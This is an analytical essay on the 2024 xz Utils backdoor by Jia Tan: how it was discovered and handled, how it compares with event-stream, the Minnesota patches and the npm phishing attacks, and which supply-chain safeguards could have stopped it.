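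Debian's team passed the report to Red Hat, and Freund also wrote to a private list for distributors' security staff. Everyone involved kept the discovery secret for a short time so that they could prepare clean packages before the attackers or anyone else reacted. In its account of the response, Red Hat says its staff searched VirusTotal, a large database of known malicious files, for the backdoor's compiled file and found no match. They also brought in CISA, the American government's cybersecurity agency, which set up a shared space that 48 organisations eventually joined.

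Red Hat assigned the backdoor the number CVE-2024-3094. CVE numbers are the standard labels for known security flaws, and they do not normally cover malware, because a software maker usually cannot control it. This raised the question of whether the backdoor should have one, but the malware was part of the maker's own release, and administrators needed a name to search for.

Debian removed the backdoored version on the afternoon of 28 March, about seventeen hours after Siewior had packaged 5.6.1. It went back to the older 5.4.5 code but numbered the replacement "5.6.1+really5.4.5-1", because computers normally install an update only if its version number is higher than the one they have.

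The public note with this update did not explain the reason for it. On the morning of 29 March, Nader, who was considering Jia Tan's request to Ubuntu, noticed that Debian had gone back to 5.4.5 and decided to investigate. Freund's public warning appeared about seven hours later. The information had already leaked by then, according to the Fedora packager, who described on Hacker News an accidental break in the embargo and a rush the night before to replace the package.

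Freund published his findings on Good Friday. In a later message he apologised for doing so just before a holiday weekend and thanked the many people who had helped. Among them, Florian Weimer had isolated the compiled backdoor, and Vegard Nossum had written a script that administrators could use to check their machines.

Distributions could replace the library quickly, but it was harder to know what else to trust because some had built other packages on machines with the backdoor. On 30 March Debian stopped its package builds and began to reinstall the build machines from its stable release. Red Hat required its staff to reinstall every company system that had run an affected Fedora version. Ubuntu accepted Debian's older code on the same day (Langasek, 2024, *xz-utils 5.6.1+really5.4.5-1 (Accepted)*). Its developers then postponed the 24.04 beta by a week and rebuilt all of the release's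 packages.

GitHub disabled the xz repository and suspended both maintainers' accounts, which also hindered the investigation. On 30 March, Wielaard could not find the false Valgrind fix on GitHub and asked whether anyone had a copy. Another participant found it on Collin's own server. GitHub restored Collin's account on 2 April and the repository a week later.

Jia Tan had also prepared 5.4.5, the older release that distributions returned to. The packager on Hacker News wanted to treat even older versions as suspect until someone had checked them. Collin later checked their archives and found them clean. He released 5.6.2, without the backdoor, on 29 May 2024, and Debian adopted it in June.

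### What remained afterwards

Red Hat Enterprise Linux 10, still in preparation in 2024, contained xz 5.4.6. That version had no backdoor, but Jia Tan had signed it, and the source package included jia_tan_pubkey.txt for checking the signature. In Red Hat's bug tracker, a developer marked this as a problem that had to be fixed before release, "since we're going to look stupid" otherwise. Version 5.6.2 replaced 5.4.6.

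In August 2025 the security company Binarly reported that at least 35 images on Docker Hub still contained the backdoor, including some from Debian. An image is a ready-made file system from which people start containers, isolated programs that behave somewhat like small separate machines. Debian's developers declined to remove their images, saying they were old development builds kept for historical purposes and that nobody should use them in place of newer ones.

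Binarly counted stored images, so we cannot tell from its count how many people were running them. To exploit a container, an attacker needed the private key and a connection to the modified sshd running inside it. Most containers do not run sshd. The risk was therefore small, but while the images remained available, someone could build a new system on one by mistake.

### Luck and the other warnings

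Schneier on Security wrote that the backdoor was "pretty much accidentally discovered" and that the world was really lucky, because it was weeks away from being in both Debian and Red Hat Linux. But Debian's next stable release did not come until August 2025, and Red Hat Enterprise Linux 10 had an older version of xz. The timing was tighter for Ubuntu 24.04, which came out less than a month after Freund's warning. Ubuntu supports such releases for years, and companies run many servers on them. Ubuntu 24.04 shipped with the restored 5.4.5 code, according to Launchpad's *xz-utils source package in Noble*.

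The discovery looks less like a single accident because other people had already seen signs of trouble. Many of Scott's tests had failed, Jones had traced the fault to the right function, and a PostgreSQL user had complained about Valgrind. Systemd's developers were about to remove the link that the attack needed.

But none of these warnings was leading to a discovery on its own. Fedora had closed its investigation on 9 March, after accepting Jia Tan's explanation and seeing the errors disappear. The systemd change would have blocked the attack on systems that adopted it, but would not have revealed it. Nader's doubts on 29 March came from Debian's rollback, which resulted from Freund's work. Only Freund is known to have connected the Valgrind errors with something else, and he could do so because he happened to know about both.

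The slow logins were the warning that Jia Tan had not explained away. If the backdoor had reached Ubuntu's users, thousands of administrators would have faced a half-second delay on every connection, and some of them measure such delays carefully. Someone would probably have investigated eventually, but perhaps only after months of use on real servers. In the meantime, Jia Tan could have made the backdoor's search faster to remove the symptom, as with the Valgrind fault. Luckily, Freund looked in March, when nearly all of the affected systems were still development versions.

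## What Jia Tan was permitted to do and what Jia Tan could bring about

On 28 March 2024, the day before Freund published his warning, Jia Tan had permission to change the code of xz Utils, build and sign its releases, edit its web pages and receive its bug reports. These permissions covered only one compression project. Nobody had given Jia Tan permission to run commands on other people's machines, but whoever held the backdoor's private key could have done so on machines across the world that had installed the backdoored release from Debian's unstable distribution or Fedora Rawhide and were accepting SSH logins.

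### From an email to a command on a stranger's server

Jia Tan's authority grew in steps, and at most of them someone or something else had to pass the work along:

| Stage | Permission Jia Tan held | What Jia Tan did | Who or what carried it further | Resulting authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing to the mailing list | Only what anyone had | Sent small, useful patches | Collin, who merged them | Changes to the official code, if Collin agreed |
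| Gaining a share in the project | Still only what anyone had | Reviewed code and planned a release, while probably invented users complained | Collin, who granted commit access and later releases | Changes that Collin had not approved first |
| Hiding the payload | Commit access | Added two test files | The repository, which supplied the files for the release archive | Hidden code in the project, with nothing to start it |
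| Publishing the release | Building and signing archives | Put an altered build script in the archive | Nobody; Jia Tan could do this alone | Control over the exact files that packagers would use |
| Entering the distributions | None over any distribution | Published a faster version and wrote to Fedora | Packagers, and the systems that copy Debian's packages to Ubuntu | Code running on the distributions' build machines |
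| Building the package | None over those machines | Nothing more | The build tools, which ran the script | A backdoor in the distributions' official packages |
| Starting sshd | None over any server | Nothing more | Administrators who installed updates, and the loader that put liblzma into sshd | A changed login check in a program with full control of the machine |
| Sending a command | Only what anyone who could reach the server had | Would have sent a command signed with the private key | The altered sshd | Any command on a stranger's server |

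Only two of these stages, hiding the payload and publishing the release, required a permission that most people lacked. The first and last stages in the table required no special permission, since anyone may write to a public mailing list and anyone may try to log in to a server that faces the internet. Someone auditing Jia Tan's access rights in early 2024 would have found a maintainer with the usual rights over one project and no rights at Debian, at Fedora or on any server.

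Collin's grants turned Jia Tan's authority to change xz Utils into permission. In June 2022 Jia Tan could get a change in if Collin agreed to it. By the end of the year Jia Tan could make the change directly, and Collin could only object afterward. Collin often did object, so the payload still had to look like damaged test data. The right to build releases was more useful to an attacker than the right to commit changes, because fewer people looked at the release archives than at the repository.

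A position in one project can also help someone gain a position in another. In March 2024, for example, Collin proposed listing Jia Tan as a maintainer of the Linux kernel's xz code. Cox suggests in the *Timeline of the xz open source attack* that the ability to send xz patches to the kernel would have given Jia Tan useful leverage. Jia Tan might therefore have been able to bring about more than the table lists if Freund had not investigated his slow logins.

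### Where trust did the work and where code did

Until Collin shared control of the project, Jia Tan's influence came almost entirely from Collin's trust. The code mattered at this stage because it was good, and each useful patch gave Collin another reason to rely on its author.

Once a distribution began to build the package, trust in Jia Tan no longer mattered. The compiler and the loader work the same way whoever wrote the code. Even if Collin had expelled Jia Tan from the project on 10 March, the backdoor already in Debian would have kept working.

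Jia Tan's backdoor needed two test files and an altered build script. Collin might well have accepted the test files in a pull request from a stranger, since a decompressor has to be tested on damaged files. But the files did nothing without the script, and only someone who built the releases could put the script in the release archive while keeping it out of the repository.

If Jia Tan had held the same rights but published a backdoor in plain, readable code, somebody would probably have noticed before the release spread widely. Collin was still reading commits closely enough to find a one-byte error, and packagers can compare a new version with the old one.

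The Valgrind errors of March 2024 show how trust and contributed code worked together. The hidden code had failed where outsiders could see it, and Jones had turned off the feature it needed. Jia Tan's position as maintainer made the false explanation believable, but Jones was also waiting for the errors to stop, so Jia Tan had to repair the backdoor. Jones would have had much less reason to accept two replacement binary files from an unknown person.

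Jia Tan wrote to Fedora for weeks to persuade it to package the new version, whereas Debian packaged version 5.6.0 within two days, without any known request. Debian's packager could trust xz Utils because the project had published sound releases for years, and had no need to form an opinion of Jia Tan as a person. Jia Tan could use that trust by publishing under the project's name.

Other attacks and attempted attacks relied much more heavily on one ingredient, so they help to show what each can achieve.

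### Event-stream, where asking was enough

The nearest precedent is event-stream, a package for handling data that arrives piece by piece. Developers get it from npm, the main public collection of JavaScript packages. *A Systematic Analysis of the Event-Stream Incident* (Arvanitis, Ntousakis and colleagues, 2022) puts the package's 2018 downloads at about two million a week in one place and more than 1.5 million in another. The creator of event-stream, Dominic Tarr, had written over 450 npm packages.

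In August or early September 2018, an account called right9ctrl offered to help maintain event-stream and to add a feature that another user had asked about three years earlier. Tarr accepted and gave the account full publishing rights on npm.

Accounts differ on whether right9ctrl contributed to event-stream before Tarr handed it over. *The event-stream vulnerability*, published by CNCF, a foundation that supports open-source projects for cloud computing, puts a series of meaningful contributions before the transfer. Arvanitis and colleagues put the transfer first, followed by harmless commits that included updated dependencies, some examples and the removal of a stray space. Their order is probably right, because Tarr said at the time that someone had emailed to ask for the module and he had handed it over.

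On 9 September right9ctrl made event-stream depend on a second package, flatmap-stream, and released the result as version 3.3.6. The dependency accepted a range of flatmap-stream versions, and on 5 October a version in that range appeared with malicious code. Many projects were set to take any compatible update of event-stream, so they received both packages without anyone choosing either. Right9ctrl had meanwhile removed the dependency and released version 4.0.0, so anyone who looked at the newest version would have found it clean.

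The target was Copay, an application for storing Bitcoin. The attacker had encrypted most of the malicious code with Copay's package description as the key, so it stayed unreadable in any other project. According to npm's *Details about the event-stream incident* (2018), the encrypted data was in a file disguised as test data. When Copay's developers built a release, the code wrote itself into a file in a barcode library. Arvanitis and colleagues found that the code restored the original file when the build ended.

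On users' devices, the code looked for accounts with more than 100 Bitcoin or 1,000 Bitcoin Cash and sent their private keys to a server in Malaysia. Copay at first said that no public version had contained the code, but later confirmed that versions 5.0.2 to 5.1.0 did. The code was discovered because it used an outdated encryption function, which produced a warning in another project. A developer reported the warning on 29 October, and npm removed the code nearly a month later.

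Much of this resembles the xz backdoor, including the fake test data and the tampering that left no trace in the source files after a build. The gap between permission and authority is also similar, since right9ctrl had rights over one small package and obtained the keys to strangers' money. The main difference is that Jia Tan worked on xz Utils for over a year before getting commit access, while right9ctrl apparently only had to ask.

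In *statement on event-stream compromise*, Tarr, posting as dominictarr (2018), explained why he had agreed. He had shared publishing rights before, as many npm developers did, and the newcomer seemed to be trying to help. He no longer used the package and wrote that "you get literally nothing from maintaining a popular package". He saw a module as a kind of property that its owner was responsible for and could give away but not sell or rent. Someone in that position has good reason to welcome volunteers and little incentive to investigate them.

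The event-stream attack makes it hard to defend Cox's claim, as worded in his timeline, that xz seemed to be the first serious supply-chain attack known to have hit widely used open-source software. A supply-chain attack reaches a program's users through something the program is built from. Event-stream was widely used, and the attack on it had been public for more than five years when Cox wrote. Arvanitis and colleagues write that it directly affected several users, whereas nobody is known to have entered a machine through the xz backdoor.

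Cox's claim could still be true if "serious" refers to the damage an attack might have done, because control of servers is worth far more than the contents of some wallets. It seems safer to make the narrower claim that the xz attack may be the first known case in which someone spent years earning a maintainer's position to attack a basic component of Linux.

### The Minnesota patches, where strangers sent flawed code

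In 2020, Qiushi Wu and Kangjie Lu, two researchers at the University of Minnesota, tested whether a patch from someone who had not earned trust could fix a minor bug and also introduce a vulnerability. They sent small patches to Linux kernel developers from anonymous email accounts.

Wu and Lu (2020) describe the method in *Clarifications on the “hypocrite commit” work (FAQ)*. A program searched the kernel for places where one more condition would create a vulnerability. A typical missing condition was that the kernel used memory after releasing it. The researchers found three such places that they could connect to real minor bugs. They then wrote three patches, each under five lines, that appeared to fix the minor bugs but also supplied the missing conditions.

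If a maintainer replied that a patch looked good, the researchers planned to reveal the flaw at once and send a correct version. They reported that this kept all three flawed patches out of the kernel.

The programme committee of the conference that had accepted their paper later examined the patches (IEEE S&P, 2021). It counted five, sent from two anonymous Gmail addresses. The researchers had sent one by accident, and it was unrelated to the study. Another was valid, and the kernel's developers accepted it. The other three were flawed, and the developers did not accept them, though not necessarily because of the flaws. The committee found the paper's account ambiguous and in places misleading, and concluded that the experiments did not give convincing evidence for the paper's main claims. Wu and Lu withdrew the paper before the committee could vote on retracting it.

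Three patches, rejected for mixed reasons, are weak evidence of how often reviewers would catch a planted flaw. The researchers had also collected 138 earlier patches by other people that had introduced bugs into open-source software, which is better evidence that reviewers miss bugs.

In November 2021, Jia Tan submitted a change to libarchive that weakened a safety measure, and it passed review although the account had almost no record. Flawed code can therefore get through without much trust in its author. But this change gave Jia Tan very little, since anyone who noticed the weakness could have exploited it or submitted a fix. With the xz backdoor, by contrast, Jia Tan had a private key that kept others out and the right to publish a new version when the first one failed.

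The affair also showed how developers respond when they lose trust in a source of patches. On 6 April 2021 Aditya Pakki, from the same university, sent kernel developers another buggy patch. According to LWN, one developer questioned it the next day and another rejected it the day after. Two weeks later the senior maintainer Greg Kroah-Hartman told Pakki to stop sending patches known to be invalid, and accused Pakki's professor of "playing around with the review process".

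The April patch came from a separate project, according to the programme committee. The kernel's technical advisory board investigated, and its report did not support the wider suspicion. Machek (2021) wrote in a summary for other kernel developers, *Report on University of Minnesota Breach-of-Trust Incident*, that there had been some deception in 2020. By then the board had re-reviewed 435 commits connected with the university, according to Tom's Hardware's *Linux Foundation Issues Frosty Final Judgment in UMN Scandal*. Three years later, Collin had to re-review Jia Tan's work. A maintainer who trusts a contributor saves effort reviewing each patch, but may have to do all of that work later if the trust proves mistaken.

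### The OpenJS emails, where persuasion failed

On 15 April 2024, a little over two weeks after Freund's warning, the OpenJS Foundation and the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) announced that someone might have tried a similar takeover elsewhere. OpenJS hosts JavaScript projects, and OpenSSF is an industry body.

*Open Source Security (OpenSSF) and OpenJS Foundations Issue Alert for Social Engineering* (Bender Ginn and Arasaratnam, 2024) describes a series of similar emails sent to OpenJS under different names. The senders urged OpenJS to update one of its popular projects to fix critical vulnerabilities, without saying what these were. They also asked to become maintainers, although they had done little for the project. OpenJS gave none of them special access. Its staff noticed a similar pattern in two projects it did not host, and raised their concerns with OpenJS leaders and CISA.

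The alert calls this a "credible takeover attempt", and the overlapping email addresses suggest that the senders were working together. But it does not name the project or identify the senders, who may have been attackers or just people who wanted a well-known project on their CVs and asked for it clumsily. The alert also overstates what is known about Jia Tan by treating the libarchive change as a deliberate test of who would notice, which nobody has shown.

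If the senders were attackers, they had copied only part of what happened at xz Utils. Kumar and Ens complained about delays but never asked for a role themselves. Jia Tan was supplying patches at the same time, so Collin already had a capable candidate when he decided he needed help. At OpenJS, the people applying the pressure wanted the role themselves and had no contributions to support their request.

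Right9ctrl had no work to point to either, and still succeeded. Who received the request probably mattered more than how good it was. Tarr could give event-stream away on his own and was glad to be rid of it, whereas the OpenJS emails went to a council, and the project had security policies. In this respect xz Utils was closer to event-stream. Przymus and Durieux describe a quiet project with a single developer and about ten active people on its chat channel. But Collin cared who took over, and a request with no work behind it would probably not have convinced him.

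### The npm phishing, where attackers stole the permission

Attackers can also skip this kind of persuasion and take over a maintainer's account. On 8 September 2025, Krebs on Security (2025) reported that this had happened to Josh Junon, who helped maintain several very popular npm packages. An email told Junon to update the two-factor login on his npm account. He entered his details and a one-time code on a fake npm website, whose address the attackers appear to have registered two days before sending the email. They used the details to log in as him and change the account's email address, temporarily locking him out.

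The attackers then added malicious code to at least 18 packages, which together had more than two billion downloads a week. The code ran in web browsers and redirected cryptocurrency payments to the attackers. *Widespread npm Supply Chain Attack*, by the security company Wiz, reports that before the attack, 99% of the cloud environments Wiz had data on contained at least one of the packages. The malicious code reached at least 10% of the environments in the roughly two hours that the altered versions were available. The 10% figure counts environments with a copy of the code, and a copy on a server does not mean that anyone lost money.

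By this measure, an attacker with a stolen account achieved more in two hours than Jia Tan did in two years, since Jia Tan's release had reached mainly development versions of Linux after five weeks. But Junon, the phishing victim, was honest and could say that the new versions were not his. When Aikido, a security company that scans new packages, spotted the changes and wrote to him on the social network Bluesky, he replied that he knew and was already cleaning up.

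Nobody could do this for xz Utils, because the maintainer who answered the error reports was also the attacker. Jia Tan's years of work therefore did more to delay discovery than to spread the backdoor to more systems. If someone had instead stolen Collin's signing key and published the same archive in his name, Debian might have packaged it just as quickly, but Collin would have seen a release he had not made.

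Charlie Eriksen, a researcher at Aikido, wanted npm and GitHub to require better proof that new code comes from an account's owner, not just from someone with access to the account. That would have exposed the attackers who used Junon's account. Jia Tan would have passed the check, because the xz releases did come from the account's owner.

Some attacks of this kind make further attacks possible. In August 2025, attackers compromised nx, a set of development tools with up to six million downloads a week. Their code searched developers' machines for login tokens and keys, and published what it found in new public repositories under the victims' GitHub accounts. GitHub has since described a year-long pattern of attacks that steal credentials to spread to more projects. In these attacks, the authority to run code on a developer's machine gives attackers the developer's permissions, which they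 can use to repeat the process in another project.

Long persuasion can also be a way to steal access. In March 2026 attackers published malicious versions of axios, a widely used JavaScript package. Solar Designer (2026), in *Axios Supply-Chain Attack*, relayed the lead maintainer's explanation that the attackers had impersonated other people, set up a fake Slack workspace and a Microsoft Teams meeting, and so gained access to the maintainer's computer. The deception was perhaps as careful as the one aimed at Collin, but the maintainer never had to decide whether the attackers deserved a place in the project.

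### Whether this was only the abuse of a permission

A sceptic could say that the distinction between permission and authority adds nothing here. As a maintainer, Jia Tan had Collin's permission to change the code and build releases, and used it dishonestly. Organisations have always had to worry about insiders. Przymus and Durieux give this objection some support when they write that Jia Tan used the position of maintainer to carry out the attack.

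But nobody who gave Jia Tan rights over xz Utils could have given anyone rights over those servers. Collin could not log in to the machines of Debian's users, so he could not pass on that right. The servers' owners could have granted it, but they never did so, directly or through anyone else, and hardly any of them would have heard of Jia Tan.

By installing an update, the owners did allow liblzma to run inside sshd with full control of the machine. But they gave this permission to a program, for the ordinary running of their own systems. Jia Tan could act on these servers only through liblzma, as Bob could act only through Alice in Miller's example.

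Comparing distributions is a better test than the analogy. Arch Linux and Debian both packaged the releases that Jia Tan had signed, and Jia Tan had the same permissions with respect to both. The releases created a way into Debian machines, but on Arch they produced a working compression library because of packaging choices Arch had made for unrelated reasons.

Fedora's third build of 5.6.0 was clean as well, because Jones had turned off ifunc to stop the Valgrind errors, without knowing that a backdoor was causing them. Systemd's developers were about to remove the link between sshd and liblzma on many more systems. None of these people took away any of Jia Tan's rights, but each choice reduced what Jia Tan could bring about. The abused permission alone therefore cannot explain why the same abuse had such different effects.

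The authority could also outlast the permission. GitHub suspended Jia Tan's account in March 2024, but if someone later ran sshd from one of the backdoored images on Docker Hub and exposed it to the internet, the holder of the private key could presumably still get in.

The objection is partly right. Jia Tan abused granted permissions by hiding the payload and publishing the release. Neither act required breaking any access control, and without Collin's grants the attack would have needed another way in. The betrayal is the first thing to consider when deciding whom to blame or whether to share control of a project.

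The sceptic is also right that Jia Tan did not create most of this authority, because Collin already had it. Once distributors had patched sshd in a way that made it load liblzma, whoever published xz Utils could put code into the login program of a great many servers. Collin did not ask for this, and the distributors did not need his agreement, because they were patching somebody else's software. When he let Jia Tan publish releases, he shared that power as well, probably without having any reason to think of it as his. Jia Tan added the hidden code and the means of keeping it hidden.

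The objection does not apply to Kumar, Ens and Hans Jansen. They had no permissions to abuse, and anything they achieved came from writing to people who had permissions.

The two descriptions also suggest different fixes. If the problem was a dishonest maintainer, projects should choose their maintainers more carefully, though Collin's experience shows how hard that is when only one person volunteers. If the problem was also how much a maintainer could affect, distributors can reduce the danger without judging anyone's character, for example by keeping a compression library out of the program that decides who may log in.

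## Which safeguards would have broken the chain

Within weeks of Freund's warning, Lins and colleagues divided the attack into five stages and considered which known defenses might have interrupted each one. Jia Tan needed every stage to succeed, so one effective safeguard would have stopped the attack. They presented their analysis as preliminary, and later work has examined several of the ideas more closely.

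| Stage | What the attack needed | Safeguards that act here |
|---|---|---|
| Building trust | An overworked maintainer who wanted help | Paid maintainers, identity checks, tools that flag unusual behavior |
| Preparation | The ifunc code and the change to Google's fuzz testing | A second reviewer |
| Injecting the backdoor | Two disguised test files in the repository | A second reviewer, readable instructions for making test files |
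| Deployment | An altered build script in the archive that packagers used | Building from the repository, comparing builds, build records, a second person for releases |
| Exploitation | liblzma running inside sshd | Fewer dependencies, isolation of libraries |

### Building from the public repository

The altered build script was only in the release archives. A distribution that built version 5.6.0 from the repository would have received the two test files but nothing to start the code inside them. Building from the repository would therefore have stopped the attack in the form Jia Tan gave it.

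GitHub automatically makes an archive of the repository for each release. Malka (2025), in *How NixOS and reproducible builds could have detected the xz backdoor*, argues that distributions should use these archives wherever they can, because an attacker would have to break into GitHub to alter one. Malka is a NixOS developer, and NixOS packagers usually do this already. But they built xz from Jia Tan's archive because building it from the repository requires Autoconf, and building Autoconf in NixOS requires xz. Jia Tan's archive avoided this circular dependency because it included the script that Autoconf would have generated.

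Most projects have more ordinary reasons for making their own archives. The practice is older than Git, and an archive can include finished manuals and build files that save packagers work. Lins and colleagues looked at about 61 Debian packages that popular server programs depend on and found only 10 that used the automatic archive. They could not trace the source of another nine. Some projects have no public repository to build from, such as the mail server Postfix, whose maintainer refuses to share code before releasing it.

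Debian had no general rule on this by late 2025. Kekäläinen reports in *Could the XZ backdoor have been detected* that 93% of Debian's source packages had a Git repository on Debian's own server. Coreutils and Bash, which nearly every Linux system needs, did not. These repositories track Debian's packaging work, and nothing forces their contents to match what a packager uploads.

Packagers could instead keep using the archives and compare each one with the repository. Someone proposed automating this check for NixOS, but Malka thinks it would fail in practice because archives and repositories often differ for harmless reasons. Josefsson, in *Verified Reproducible Tarballs*, says checking every archive by hand is hard and boring, and favors archives that anyone can regenerate exactly from the repository. The database project PostgreSQL already does this. But the upstream project has to make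 its archives reproducible, and at xz Utils that job would have fallen to Jia Tan. The method would have helped only if distributions had refused archives they could not regenerate.

Some developers doubt that building Debian's package from Git would have stopped the attack. Vincent Bernat argued on a Debian mailing list in April 2024 that the attacker would just have put the script in Git. Another participant replied that more developers now build and test from the repository than from archives. A reader commenting on LWN thought nobody would have noticed the script in Git either, and that the mismatch between Git and the archive had made it easy to spot.

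Bernat is right that Jia Tan had the access to do this. But Jia Tan put the payload in the repository and left the script out, presumably because the script was more likely to attract attention there. Collin was reading the commits, and the script would have stayed in the public history under Jia Tan's name. Building from the repository would have made the attack riskier, though perhaps not impossible. A participant in the Python developers' discussion *Should any conclusions be drawn from the xz backdoor?* pointed out that a well-hidden backdoor could sit in a repository for years.

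### Reproducible and isolated builds

Debian began requiring reproducible builds in May 2026. Gevers (2026), in *bits from the release team*, announced that Debian would block new packages from its testing collection if others could not rebuild them exactly, and would also block updates that made existing packages unreproducible. Gevers later added that maintainers could request exceptions. According to Linuxiac's *Debian Now Blocks Non-Reproducible Packages from Testing*, more than 98% of packages for the next stable release already met the standard.

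Requiring reproducible builds would not have stopped the xz backdoor. Anyone checking Debian's package by rebuilding it would have started from the same altered archive and produced the same backdoored library. Reproducible builds help against an attacker who tampers with the build machine, as at the software company SolarWinds, where intruders planted a program that changed the source code during each build.

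Malka proposes that a distribution build xz twice, once from the maintainer's archive and once from GitHub's, and compare the results. Since xz builds reproducibly, a difference would be a reason to investigate. On Debian or Fedora, this would have exposed the backdoor. On NixOS, the two builds would probably have matched, because the hidden script acted only in Debian and RPM builds. The method requires an extra build, and it would miss a malicious script that was also in the repository.

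The altered script also read test files while compiling the library, which no legitimate build needed to do. *Build Code is Still Code* (2026) proposes running each phase of a build in a sandbox that contains only the files it needs. Source files would be available during compilation, and test files only when the tests ran. This would have kept the backdoor out of liblzma even if Jia Tan had put the script in the repository. To get around it, Jia Tan would have had to put the payload among the files that the compiler reads, where it would have been much harder to explain. The drawback is that someone has to work out which files each phase of each package needs.

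Lins and colleagues make the related suggestion of storing the commands that create test files instead of the finished files. Jia Tan would then have needed believable commands for producing 88 kilobytes of disguised machine code. Storing commands would have been awkward for xz Utils, since earlier developers had made many of the test files by hand.

### Signatures and build records

Kekäläinen notes that packagers who check a signature still have to find out separately whose key made it. Doing so would not have helped here, because the key belonged to an authorized maintainer, Jia Tan.

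Several stronger measures have the same problem. Two-factor login and hardware keys protect only against someone who steals a maintainer's account. A transparency log publicly records every release so that maintainers can notice any they did not make. Jia Tan would have seen no unexpected releases in it. Collin might have checked the log, but he already knew that Jia Tan was publishing releases.

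A build record, often called provenance, states who or what built a file, with which instructions and from which sources. SLSA, an industry framework, defines a format for these records. Provenance would have helped if distributions had accepted only archives that a hosting service had built from the public repository, because Jia Tan could then have added the script only by changing the repository or the public build instructions. A record accurately stating that Jia Tan made the archive on a personal computer would not have helped. Lins and colleagues recommend moving archive creation to hosting services. They also suggest logging the exact source version of each release so that others can rebuild and check it.

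*Closing the Chain* (Hamer, Hines and colleagues, 2025) measured how well ten security frameworks cover the xz attack, the SolarWinds attack and the 2021 flaw in the logging library Log4j. It drew the attackers' techniques from 106 reports and matched them to 73 recommended tasks. It found 29 tasks that would counter at least one technique used in the xz attack. SLSA included 7% of these, and OpenSSF Scorecard, which rates projects on their security practices, included 14%. A broad US government standard included the most, at 69%.

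These percentages do not measure how likely a framework was to stop the attack. A task counted if it countered any technique, even one the attacker could have done without, and SLSA is deliberately narrow. The task that ranked highest across all three incidents was role-based access control, which gives people only the rights their role requires, but a maintainer's role at xz Utils required the right to make releases.

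Adoption is also uneven. *S3C2 Summit 2025-07* (Hamer, Morrison and colleagues, 2026) records a July 2025 meeting of 12 people from six US government agencies. Participants valued in-toto, a system for recording and verifying each step of a build, but wanted a simpler version. One said that some companies were making their projects open source just to avoid having to attest to how they were built.

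### A second reviewer for every change and release

GitHub lets a project block a change until another person has approved it. Whether this would have stopped Jia Tan depends on what that person would have had to check.

Reviewing commits would probably not have been enough, since both test files would have passed inspection. The podcast Open Source Security (2025), introducing an interview with Kekäläinen, called the backdoor nearly impossible to detect.

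Releases would have been easier to check. If the project had required Collin to build every archive himself and compare it with Jia Tan's, he would have found the altered script without having to understand it. He had made this comparison for version 5.4.5 because of a small fault. The project had a second person who could have done this work, since Collin committed Jia Tan's Landlock change within days of the first backdoored release, although *Closing the Chain* says he was on a break from the internet when the backdoor went in.

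The main objection to a two-person rule is that xz had only one active maintainer for most of its history. In a project like that, the rule either stops all work or becomes a formality. If distributions had demanded a second approver from Collin in 2022, the obvious candidate would have been Jia Tan. The LWN reader NYKevin (2025), in *Long battle*, noted that a company can order its programmers to review each other's code and build it on a central system, while volunteer projects mostly cannot. Even having many maintainers may not help much. At the July 2025 summit, someone remarked that in a project with 100 maintainers, some of the other 99 should be reading each change, but nobody is.

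Reviewers could come from outside the project. Cargo Vet, a tool for the Rust programming language, checks a project's dependencies against audits by people the project trusts, so many projects can share the work. Enyedi proposes going further, with collections of software modules that outside reviewers have certified. Debian already has a packager between the project and its users, who could have compared the release archive with the repository. Outside review moves the work from an unpaid maintainer to the people who benefit from the software, although many packagers are volunteers too.

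Applying the rule only once a project has a second maintainer would have been early enough for xz Utils, since Jia Tan attacked more than a year after getting commit access. But this assumes that the two people are independent. Hans Jansen sent the ifunc patches and Jia Tan merged them, so two people appeared to have handled the change. If Collin had left by then, one attacker with two accounts could have satisfied the rule.

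### Fewer dependencies and isolated libraries

Distributions could have kept liblzma out of sshd by having sshd notify systemd at startup without using libsystemd, and systemd's developers were already making the compression libraries load only on demand. Either change would have stopped this attack, no matter who maintained xz Utils or how well anyone reviewed it. A program loses little by not loading a library it doesn't use, and sshd didn't use liblzma.

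A program that does need a library can run it in a separate process with few rights. After a serious flaw called Stagefright, Android's developers did this with the code that decodes audio and video. Chromium and Firefox also split their work among restricted processes. If libsystemd had used liblzma this way, the hidden code would have started in a process with no access to sshd's memory.

Passing data between processes takes time, but Lins and colleagues think browsers and Android show that the delay is manageable. They see the programmers' time as the bigger obstacle, since each of these sandboxes needed its own design. In 2024 they knew of no general tool that would automatically separate any library a developer marked. CHERI, a processor design that enforces capabilities in hardware, could separate code within one process without this delay, but it was not in practical use.

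Distributions can also limit how many machines receive a new release at first. *Closing the Chain* credits Debian's staged introduction of packages with reducing the number of affected systems. The summit's participants discussed a newer version of the idea, in which the JavaScript tool pnpm can wait a set time before accepting a release. Waiting 35 days would just have avoided xz 5.6.0, which came out 34 days before Freund's warning. But Freund found the backdoor because he was running it, and he would have missed it if everyone had waited, so a delay protects most users only if someone else installs the release earlier.

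### Tools that look for unusual behavior

Welsh and colleagues looked for warning signs in the project's commits, GitHub issues and mailing list from 2008 to 2025. They examined commit sizes, working hours and writing styles. They also built a network linking each author to the files that author had changed, and calculated how central Jia Tan was to it over time. This centrality peaked around the times when Jia Tan was gaining control and inserting the backdoor.

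Their proposed system would keep such a network up to date and use it to choose files for closer testing:

S_selected = S_R ∩ S_I

S_R is the set of files connected with authors whose relationships have recently changed, for example because two people have begun to work together. S_I is the set of files over which an author's influence has recently passed a threshold. A file has to be in both sets, which should reduce false alarms.

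The researchers call this a position paper and have not tested the system. They give no thresholds or false-alarm rate, and they compare Jia Tan's commit sizes only with Collin's. Any newcomer who takes over most of a project's maintenance, honest or not, will become more central to it. Collin would have learned from an alert in 2023 that Jia Tan was becoming important to xz Utils, which was what Collin wanted. The alert might have been more useful to a distributor deciding which of its thousands of packages to examine.

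*Not In My Git Yard* (Kokkonis, Marcozzi and Zacchiroli, 2026) presents Lily, a tool that tests what code does, regardless of who contributed it. Lily feeds a program many altered inputs and records its system calls, which are requests to the operating system to, for example, open a file or start another program. It raises an alarm when an input causes the new version of the program to make a combination of calls that is unusual for that version and that the old version does not make when given the same input.

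They tried Lily on 13 open-source programs, running each test 20 times for ten minutes:

| What they tested | Commits | Releases |
|---|---|---|
| Versions with a backdoor | 13 | 50 |
| Share of runs that detected it | 90% | 83% |
| Harmless changes | 432 | 50 |
| Share of runs with a false alarm | 0.2% | 4.3% |

These are good results for a ten-minute test. The authors conclude that Lily would probably have prevented three real attacks, on PHP and two file-transfer servers, but they do not include xz among them. Lily can detect a backdoor only by triggering it, and it could not realistically have triggered the one in xz without the attacker's private key.

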